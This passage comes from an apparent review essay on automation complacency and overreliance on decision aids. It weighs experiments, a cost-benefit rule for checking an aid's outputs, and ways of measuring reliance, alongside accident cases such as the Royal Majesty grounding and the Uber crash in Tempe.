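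Some of the results fit the shortcut view better. Checking a simple fault took two readings, and students with an aid opened almost all of them. Checking the hardest faults also meant adjusting the system and watching what happened, and students left out more of these steps, especially if their aid normally did the repairs. Effort probably mattered as well as attention, since the students skipped the checks that took the most work.

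### How much one failure changes

Half the students in the second experiment had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The experimenters also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Had not seen the aid fail before** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
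| **Had seen the aid fail once** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

About 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The difference amounts to seven people, but in the longer sessions, the students who had seen a failure also checked more. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and kept this up to the end.

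The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Even as their trust recovered, the students went on checking the aid as carefully as before. Anyone who asked only about their trust would have expected them to check less carefully. Whether the early failure's effect on checking lasts longer than an afternoon matters a good deal for training.

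### The model as a loop

Parasuraman and Manzey's model combines these findings into a loop. How closely a person watches a machine at first depends on how readily they trust automation, how much attention the job leaves to spare, and how reliable and consistent the machine is.

Each time the machine is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Eventually they skip a check, and since the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens. Skipping the check seems to have saved time, so it becomes easier to skip the next one. Manzey and colleagues compare this to what other researchers have called learned carelessness. This pattern continues until the person notices a failure, and then they trust the machine less and check it more.

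Experience is slow to correct the habit of not checking a reliable aid. If the aid is right 99% of the time, only about one in 100 skipped checks would have caught an error. A person has an even chance of skipping 69 checks in a row without missing an error, and during that time their experience suggests that checking is pointless.

The correction also depends on someone noticing the failure, and people who have stopped watching are the least likely to notice it. The officers of the Royal Majesty used a failed navigation system for more than 30 hours and learned nothing from the failure, because they thought the system was working. Tan et al. describe a related problem in automation that gradually becomes less reliable without any signal of the change. Operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while doing their work, and their judgement of the machine lags behind its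 actual reliability.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports the idea that a noticed failure makes people check more, but it gives almost no support to the other half of the loop, the idea that success makes them check less and less. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. Among students who had never seen a failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were less likely to follow the wrong one, although the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Trust rose as the correct diagnoses accumulated, but the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall.

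In the first experiment, the students opened fewer readings over time, but the ones they stopped opening were useful extras they did not strictly need. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless.

The students used the aid for only about two hours at most, though, and they had just finished their training and been explicitly warned. In a real job, a decline in checking might take months. In Mosier and Skitka's study, the more experienced airline pilots missed more unannounced events than their colleagues. This is consistent with a slow decline, but experienced pilots differ from others in many ways besides how often a machine has been right for them. It is plausible that people check less as a machine keeps succeeding, but nobody has shown this as clearly as they have shown that people become careful again after it fails.

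### When the contrary evidence is in plain sight

The attention view has most trouble explaining why people follow an aid despite having evidence that it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice building up on either the wings or the tail of their aircraft, and an aid told them which. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they would have without it, even though they could feel from the aircraft's handling that the advice did not fit. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do.

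The evidence reached these pilots through the controls, so they did not have to look anywhere or click on anything to get it. A defender of the attention view can reply that people may fail to attend to a sensation just as they fail to attend to a gauge. That may be true, but if all ignored evidence counts as unattended, no commission error could count against the view. The view is testable only if a person who can accurately report the contrary evidence is counted as having attended to it.

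By that standard, the view explains most of the errors in the life-support simulation but not all, since one student in 11 reported the evidence and still followed the aid. It is much worse at explaining why some pathology experts replaced their own sound estimates with an AI's wrong ones. They had reached their answers before they saw the AI's, and they had no other task to distract them. A person who believes that the AI is usually more accurate has a reason to choose its answer over their own, even when it turns out to be wrong.

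## The view that following an accurate aid is usually reasonable

Most of the evidence so far consists of counts of the errors that people missed. On the rational-reliance view, these counts alone cannot show that anyone relied on an aid unreasonably, because checking takes time and attention, and a person who uses both sensibly will still miss some errors. A pathologist who defers to a more accurate AI will sometimes replace a correct estimate with a wrong one, but may still be more accurate over a year than a colleague who never defers.

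Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, applied this argument to monitoring in 2000. They held that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an optimal observer misses some failures. To prove complacency, an investigator has to show that the operator looked at the display less often than an optimal observer would have. Moray later used "complacent" for people who look too seldom, "sceptical" for those who look too often, and "eutectic" for those who look about as often as they should.

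### How often should a person look?

Suppose a gauge shows each fault for 10 seconds. Someone who glances at it every 10 seconds will see every fault, and someone who glances every 20 seconds will see about half. If someone's other work is too demanding to let them glance more often than every 20 seconds, they will miss about half the faults even though they are monitoring optimally.

The best interval between checks depends on how often faults arise, how long they stay visible, how much harm they do and what else needs watching. If faults become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, each check prevents a tenth as much harm, so some checks would do more good elsewhere. Paying less attention to a reliable machine may therefore be the right adjustment, up to a point, although it counts as a lapse on the attention view.

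SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, notes that the optimal rate of checking is difficult to define rigorously. Bagheri and Jamieson attempted it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), using data from their repeat of the three-task flight experiment, which had tracked the eyes of 24 participants. They also asked a few people to look at one task at a fixed rhythm, set by a metronome, and recorded how well they did it. From this they calculated that people would get the best results on the three tasks together by looking at the steering every 1.5 seconds, the engine gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

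These intervals were almost the same whether the automated routine corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%. This follows partly from how Bagheri and Jamieson set up the model, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a more reliable machine can be checked less often. The reliable routine left two failures in each ten-minute block and the unreliable one left seven. The model treated missing both as being as bad as missing all seven, so each failure of the reliable routine counted three and a half times as much. If every failure had counted equally, the reliable routine would have needed less attention, though perhaps not much less, because the model's schedule left enough time to do all three tasks almost perfectly.

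Participants whose routine was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less often than the model recommended and less often than the other groups. This is some evidence of complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard. Their monitoring got worse over the first three blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable with the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which ought to grow the longer people use a reliable machine. These participants still caught fewer failures than the other groups.

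The model is only a rough standard. It assumes that people check each task at regular intervals, but it would be sensible to check the fuel more often as it approached a limit. The estimates for steering came from five people, and those for fuel came from three.

### When is a check worth making?

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who receives an aid's outputs one at a time and can check each of them or accept it. If the reviewer accepts an output unchecked, the expected loss is the chance that it is wrong, which is 1 − reliability, multiplied by the loss that an error would cause. If the reviewer checks it, they pay the verification cost and suffer the loss only when the output is wrong and the check fails to catch it. Comparing the two gives a rule. A check pays when

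(1 − reliability) × chance of catching an error × loss > cost of checking

Suppose an error takes 100 minutes to fix, a check takes four minutes, and a check catches 90% of errors. If the aid is 94% reliable, a check saves 0.06 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4 minutes on average, so the reviewer should check. If the aid is 99% reliable, a check saves only 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not. Checking breaks even at a reliability of about 95.6%.

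An aid that is 99% reliable makes about ten errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who accepts every output loses about 1,000 minutes to those errors. A reviewer who checks every output spends 4,000 minutes checking, catches nine of the errors and loses another 100 minutes to the tenth. Accepting every output is therefore the better choice, although an experimenter who planted errors among the outputs would record it as a complete failure.

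The rule can overstate the value of checking because it leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns one in every 100 correct outputs, and each of these mistakes also wastes 100 minutes. With a 99% reliable aid, they waste an average of 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 minutes per output, slightly more than the 0.9 minutes that checking saves. Checking would then waste time overall even if the check itself took none.

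But the rule does not justify accepting everything from an aid that is reliable on average. If 900 of the 1,000 outputs concern routine cases, on which the aid is 99.9% reliable, and 100 concern unusual ones, on which it is 91% reliable, its overall reliability is still about 99%. Checking an unusual case takes four minutes and saves 8.1 on average, so the reviewer should check those 100 and accept the rest. Higher stakes also justify more checking. If an error wasted 1,000 minutes instead of 100, checking every output from the 99% reliable aid would be worthwhile.

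### Do people weigh the cost?

People don't do this arithmetic at work, but they might still check more when checking takes little effort or errors are serious. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by varying the effort and rewards involved in an AI-assisted task.

Earlier studies had found that explaining the AI's answers did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce it on hard tasks, where checking an answer without one would have taken a lot of work. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when they paid a bonus for doing the task properly. They also found that people would give up money to have an AI on a harder task, or to have one with clearer explanations.

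They concluded that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice". The effect of the bonus is the strongest evidence for this, because the bonus did not make the task or the checking easier. If people had been unable to check, or had never thought of it, extra money should have made little difference.

People can respond to incentives and effort without weighing them correctly, though. Someone who checks 5% of an aid's answers without a bonus and 10% with one is responding to the incentive, but the right share might be 50%. The shortcut view also predicts that people will check less when checking takes more work. To tell whether people's choices are reasonable, researchers need to compare them with the best choices available.

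### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual practice of calling reliance appropriate when a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, because it judges a decision by something the person could not know at the time. They look instead at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and ask how an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose between the two.

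Their "rational baseline" is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall. Their "rational benchmark" is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses the answer more likely to be right in each case. The gap between the two is the most that anyone could gain by combining the person's judgement with the AI's.

A real person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person can also follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two losses, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

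For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 and the person on 40. Always following the AI would score 60. Assume, for simplicity, that an ideal decision-maker would score 100. The person follows the AI on 70 questions, getting 50 right, and gets 20 of the other 30 right, for a total of 70. Someone who also followed the AI 70 times but chose the cases perfectly would score 90. Of the 30 points the person lost, 10 came from following the AI too often and 20 from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 40 points that the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the AI, which gives a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 50%.

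They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected this was why explanations did not help. But following the AI too often lowered their performance very little, and nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Telling these people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, unless it also helped them recognise which answers to doubt.

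Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, supports the rational-reliance view most clearly. People tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from an AI that was much better at it. In every condition where they could see the AI's answers, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of them, so deciding when to believe the AI made their results worse. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the human's answer as well as the AI's.

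These benchmarks may be too strict. Every hotel review is different, so the data cannot show how often the AI would be right about reviews just like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues scored the ideal decision-maker on the same cases it had learned from, which comes close to giving it hindsight. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, but some of the discrimination loss may still come from errors that nobody could have spotted.

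### Advice that the gauges contradict

The students in Skitka's study often followed the monitor when it contradicted gauges they knew were always right. A glance at the gauges would have caught every error, so the rule seems to require looking at them each time. Skitka wrote that the rational response was to follow the gauges.

Defenders of the students can point out that mistakes had no consequences for them, and that every glance at the gauges took their eyes off the steering. Knowing that a gauge is accurate also helps only someone who has read it, and students in the written scenarios, who had both readings, mostly chose well. The students with the monitor did better overall than those without it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because using the monitor and also glancing at the gauges before each response might have worked better still.

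This defence does not cover the airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message. On a real flight the loss could have been enormous, and by the pilots' own account the message alone did not justify the shutdown.

This view also does not cover the few people who read the contrary evidence, understand it and follow the aid anyway. They have already checked, so following the aid makes sense only if the aid is more trustworthy than the evidence against it. An aid may be more trustworthy than a pathologist's estimate by eye, but it cannot be more trustworthy than a gauge that the person knows is always right.

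### Misjudging the aid

The checking rule uses the aid's true reliability, but people have only an impression of it. Skitka's students underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing 81%, which should have made them check more. At that reliability, a check in the example with the 100-minute loss would be worth 17.1 minutes instead of 5.4.

Overestimating an aid is more dangerous, and experience is a poor guide when failures are rare. The same problem arises without automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A track crew had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they assumed it was safe to walk along the line again without having it closed. They were risking their own lives, so indifference to the consequences is unlikely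 to explain their decision.

The same article reports a proposal by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to stop using the word "complacency" and instead ask whether the person perceived the risk and whether they accepted it. On the rational-reliance view, someone who understood a small risk and accepted it for a good reason acted reasonably, but someone who misjudged the risk did so only if the information they had was misleading.

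Supporters of this view would therefore give people better information before telling them to be more careful. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were told how accurate the AI was were better at choosing which answers to accept than people who saw a heatmap explaining each answer. This is a little surprising, since one overall figure cannot show which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people compare the AI's chances of being right with their own. It would be much less useful for an aid that is excellent on routine cases and poor on unusual ones, unless the aid's makers also said which cases were which.

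### Whose loss counts?

The most serious difficulty with the view is that the person who decides whether to check often doesn't suffer the full harm of an error. A wrong dose harms the patient, and a wrong risk score can keep a defendant in jail. The doctor or judge may lose some time or reputation, or nothing if nobody discovers the mistake.

Suppose, as before, that an aid is 99% reliable and that a check catches 90% of errors and places a burden of 4 units on the reviewer, but that an error does 100 units of harm to the reviewer and 1,000 to the patient. On average, a check prevents 0.9 units of harm to the reviewer, less than the burden, so skipping it is sensible for the reviewer. It also prevents 9 units of harm to the patient, more than twice the burden. With these figures, a check is worth making whenever an error does more than about 444 units of harm in total, but a reviewer who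 considers only their own loss will skip it unless their own share is that large.

One reply is that this is a problem with incentives, and that the view explains it well. If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, an employer can get more checks by making them easier or rewarding them. The bonus in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance. But telling airline pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference, so larger stakes for the reviewer do not always lead to more checking.

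Supporters can also point out that checking can harm other patients, who wait while a doctor spends four minutes confirming a recommendation that is almost certainly right. If the doctor's time counts as a loss of 4 units and the delay does the waiting patients 6 units of harm, the total loss is 10, and the check is no longer worth making even when an error would do the patient 1,000 units of harm.

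This reply works only if someone has counted the harm on both sides, and an individual reviewer is in a poor position to do that. A doctor with 60 recommendations to approve in an hour has one minute for each. Accepting nearly all of them may be the best use of that hour, but the doctor probably did not set that workload.

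## The view that these terms blame people for bad design

On the design view, a doctor who has to approve 60 recommendations in an hour has a job that somebody else designed badly. Calling the doctor complacent blames the doctor's character, and people then tend to stop looking for other causes.

This argument is older than the terms. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, David Woods and Richard Cook recall that in 1947 investigators blamed some military air crashes on pilot error. The aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them safely, and the pilots who crashed had the information they needed. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits and traced many misreadings and wrong movements to the instruments and controls, which designers could change.

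### A label in place of an explanation

Complacency is the main example in Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), *Human factors and folk models*. They use "folk model" to mean a popular idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking it into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. SKYbrary lists some definitions of complacency that writers have offered, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion", none of which is easier to observe than complacency itself.

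Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, also argues that the reasoning is circular, a point he takes from the psychologist John Flach. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. An investigator says that a crew lost it because they were complacent, then cites the loss as evidence that they were complacent. Dekker argues that the loss is only the difference between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now. After an accident, anyone can pick out the one reading that mattered among hundreds.

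Dekker worries mainly about what happens to the people involved. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that all three are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires. If they are right, Flach's charge of circularity fails, because a researcher can measure a person's trust or awareness before anything has gone wrong.

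Complacency can be defended in a similar way, though it is not one of the three ideas they defended. Experimenters have changed how many failures people miss by varying the machine's consistency and the number of other tasks people have. The idea can also fail a test, and Bagheri and Jamieson thought it partly failed theirs. Moray and Inagaki argued only that a missed signal does not prove complacency, though Dekker cites them as having shown that complacency is nonsense.

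The critics' argument is weak when applied to laboratory studies but much stronger when applied to accidents, because investigators rarely know where people were looking and hardly ever know how often those people should have looked.

### Several causes under one name

"Overreliance" has a similar problem, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it could make some readers' decisions worse even when those readers distrusted it. They describe several ways this could happen:

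- A reader learns that unmarked areas are usually clear, and searches them less.
- The software marks many harmless areas. Dismissing them takes time, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly, or starts to ignore the marks, including correct ones.
- The reader becomes stricter about which unmarked areas count as suspicious, because the clinic can only recall so many women.

The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose a clinic can recall 40 women in every 1,000, and the software's marks lead a reader to recall ten more. To stay within the limit, the reader has to clear ten women with borderline results who would otherwise have been recalled. If one of those ten women has cancer, the reader misses it because of the software, but not because of trusting it. The reader may still find more cancers overall.

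Each cause needs a different remedy. Making readers record an opinion before they see the marks might keep them from searching less. But it takes time, which makes things harder for a reader who is already rushed, and it may not affect the stricter standard. Training readers not to be complacent would not address the last two causes.

This criticism applies only when people offer the word as a cause, as the NTSB did with the Royal Majesty.

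### The Royal Majesty

When the ship's satellite receiver lost its signal, it switched to dead reckoning and labelled its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not recognise the label. According to the NTSB, the autopilot's maker expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting, while the receiver's maker had designed it to keep sending positions. During construction, the autopilot's maker was told that a second navigation system would take over if the satellite signal failed, but was not told about dead reckoning.

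That second system, Loran-C, found the ship's position from radio stations on land. It was on the bridge, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour if the drift was steady. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, but at that rate they would have been more than five miles apart by midnight on the first day.

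The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but only from the satellite receiver. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. By then the actual gap must have been well over ten miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

They were also unlucky. At about 6.45 pm on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target just where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The target was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy and didn't mention that he hadn't seen it.

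The ship ran aground three hours after it passed that buoy. In the last two hours, the lookouts reported the unexpected lights. The second officer had set his radar to a six-mile range, and a 12-mile range would have shown him Nantucket. A correctly set depth alarm might have gone off up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB blamed the design as well as the officers. In one letter about the accident, it linked the officers' performance to "error-inducing deficiencies" in the bridge system. In another, it concluded that the grounding might not have happened if the autopilot had compared independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the oversight as the next stage of development. The cruise line gave its officers no formal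 training on the system.

The design view explains the first 30 hours better than the last three. At first, the officers had no obvious reason to suspect the receiver, because its alarm had always sounded when its positions jumped about. Later, an unconfirmed buoy, a missing buoy and strange lights were reasons to check the position, whatever the display showed. Even so, three watch officers and the captain all accepted the same wrong position, which suggests that relying on one receiver was normal on that ship.

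### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

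| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
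| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control until the operator steered | Turned the wheel |

The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay but gave her no alert when it began.

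She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Whether the driver could have stopped depends on when the woman became visible. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, and the police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react, a driver would have needed about 53 metres to stop, and so had to notice the woman at least 2.6 seconds before impact. In the video, she appears only about two seconds before impact. A driver who first saw her then would still have hit her at about 33 mph. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests, so the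 finding is plausible.

A different design would probably have saved her even with the operator looking down. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its braking on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

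Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one. It could review the videos of its operators but rarely did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Visual Expert, a website about human error in accidents, calls it surprising that the NTSB ranked the operator's failure above Uber's. The NTSB accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor a highly automated car, so Uber should have expected the operator's lapse.

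That is a good reason to hold Uber responsible, but it doesn't excuse her for streaming a show. The term "complacency" also adds little here. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, yet she had put the phone within reach before the drive began. Her 73 earlier trips around the route may have made her careless, or she may have been bored. The camera footage shows that she looked away far too much, which is enough to establish poor monitoring without guessing at her state of mind.

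### A cockpit chime, a stall and a missile battery

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in the Everglades on 29 December 1972, killing 101 people. The crew had put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing-gear light that would not come on. The aircraft then descended gently for about four minutes, probably because somebody had nudged the control column and released the autopilot's hold on altitude. The altimeters showed the descent, and nobody reacted to a half-second chime that sounded about a minute and a half before impact. The night was dark, with few lights below. The NTSB blamed the crew for failing to monitor their instruments and noted that the faulty light had distracted them.

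The word "complacency" fits Air France Flight 447 much less well. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, which the crew noticed at once. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

The displays showed the falling altitude and the raised nose, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning stopped because the measured speed had fallen too low for the computer to accept, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) presents the accident as automation complacency, saying that the pilots had the necessary training but hours of reliable automation had lulled them. But the French investigation bureau, the BEA,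 found in 2012 that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It blamed their handling of the aircraft as well as training, procedures and the way the warnings worked.

The operators of Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had far less information. On 23 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault. The battery had no direct link to the wider picture of air traffic, and the operators had about a minute to decide.

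The British board of inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the system's criteria for recognising a missile, the operators' training and the battery's isolation. Ten days after the incident the board investigated, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

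### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Air France 447 was one of her main examples.

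The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly supports Elish's argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But the operator had more control than Elish's argument assumes, since she could have watched the road. The NTSB's investigation also criticised Uber at length, but the agency states that it does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

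Courts can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Florida and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The verdict is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators always take the blame, though the driver was assigned the larger share.

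### A test for blaming the operator

These accidents suggest three questions to ask before attributing an error to complacency, automation bias or overreliance. Was there evidence at the time that the machine was wrong? Would a normal check have found that evidence? And would a different design have prevented the error?

| Accident | Was there contrary evidence? | Would a normal check have found it? | Would a different design have prevented the error? |
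|---|---|---|---|
| **Eastern 401** | Yes, on the altimeters | Yes | Probably, with an alarm that lasted longer |
| **Royal Majesty** | Yes, from Loran-C and later the lights | Yes, within the first day | Probably, by comparing the receivers |
| **Patriot and Tornado** | Very little at the battery | Probably not in a minute | Probably, with stricter criteria for a missile |
| **Air France 447** | Yes, but the stall warning was misleading | Perhaps, with better training | Perhaps, with a consistent stall warning |
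| **Tempe** | Yes, on the road ahead | Probably | Probably, with the Volvo's braking on |

A "normal check" has to mean one that competent people in that job usually make or that their procedures require, not whatever would have worked in hindsight. By that standard, it is unfair to blame the Tornado's destruction on the operators' automation bias, but the term reasonably describes what the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

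Hindsight is unfair to designers too, because after almost any accident somebody can think of an alarm that would have prevented it. It is fairer to ask whether the designers or managers had good reason to expect the error. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had described the danger in its manual. Uber had installed a camera to watch its operators, so it can hardly have assumed that they would always pay attention.

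In both cases, the operator's lapse and the design contributed to the accident, and correcting either might have prevented it. Replacing the operator leaves the next one with the same equipment. The cruise line released the second officer after the grounding. After the Tempe crash, Uber allowed the Volvo's emergency braking to work while Uber's software was driving, put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

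## What would tell the views apart, and how reliance is measured

All four views can usually explain why someone accepted a wrong answer from an aid. A doctor who signs a wrong prescription may have skipped the check, looked at the test result without taking it in, reasonably relied on a good system, or had 60 prescriptions to approve in an hour. The views differ more in what they predict over many decisions.

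| | Do people tell right advice from wrong? | Does checking respond to stakes, effort and reliability? | Does practice remove the errors? | Does changing the system help more than changing the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut view** | Poorly, because they often skip the check | Mostly to effort | No, each success strengthens the habit | Not necessarily, since easier checks and better habits should both help |
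| **Attention view** | Yes, when their attention is free | Mostly to reliability and to how busy they are | Only if they see the aid fail | Yes, if it frees attention or makes failures noticeable |
| **Rational-reliance view** | As well as their information allows | Yes, to all three | It corrects misjudgements of the aid, but some errors are not worth catching | Only if it changes costs, rewards or what people know |
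| **Design view** | Only if the system shows them what they need | Only as far as the job leaves them room | No, while the equipment and workload stay the same | Yes |

Under both the shortcut and rational-reliance views, people should check less when checking takes more work, so raising the stakes distinguishes the two views better than varying the effort. When the stakes rise, people who weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error should check more, but people who act from habit may not. Errors that persist after long practice are weak evidence for any view unless researchers also know how often people checked.

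The choice of measure matters too, because each one misses something.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the aid's. But people often agree with an aid that hasn't influenced them. Suppose a doctor and an aid are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will give the same answer on about 68 questions even if the doctor never sees the aid's answers, because both will be right on about 64 and both wrong on about four.

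The switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person changes an initial answer to the aid's, leaves out these coincidences. In this example, the doctor and the aid disagree on 32 questions, and each is right on 16 of them. If the doctor switches on 16, the switch rate is 50% and final agreement is 84%. The doctor ends up with 96 right answers if the aid was right on all 16 of those questions, but only 64 if it was wrong on all of them. The switch rate and final agreement are the same in both cases.

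*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported agreement, eight reported the switch rate, and 13 reported overreliance. A simple count of accepted wrong answers has the same flaw as agreement, because it includes the four questions the doctor would have got wrong anyway.

In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered, saw the advice and then answered again. Researchers need the first answer to know whether the advice changed anything, so *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. But people may stick to an answer they have already given, and chatbot users often see the chatbot's answer before forming their own. These experiments therefore probably understate overreliance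 in everyday use and overstate underreliance.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an AI advises 60%, and the pathologist settles on 55%, the weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33.)

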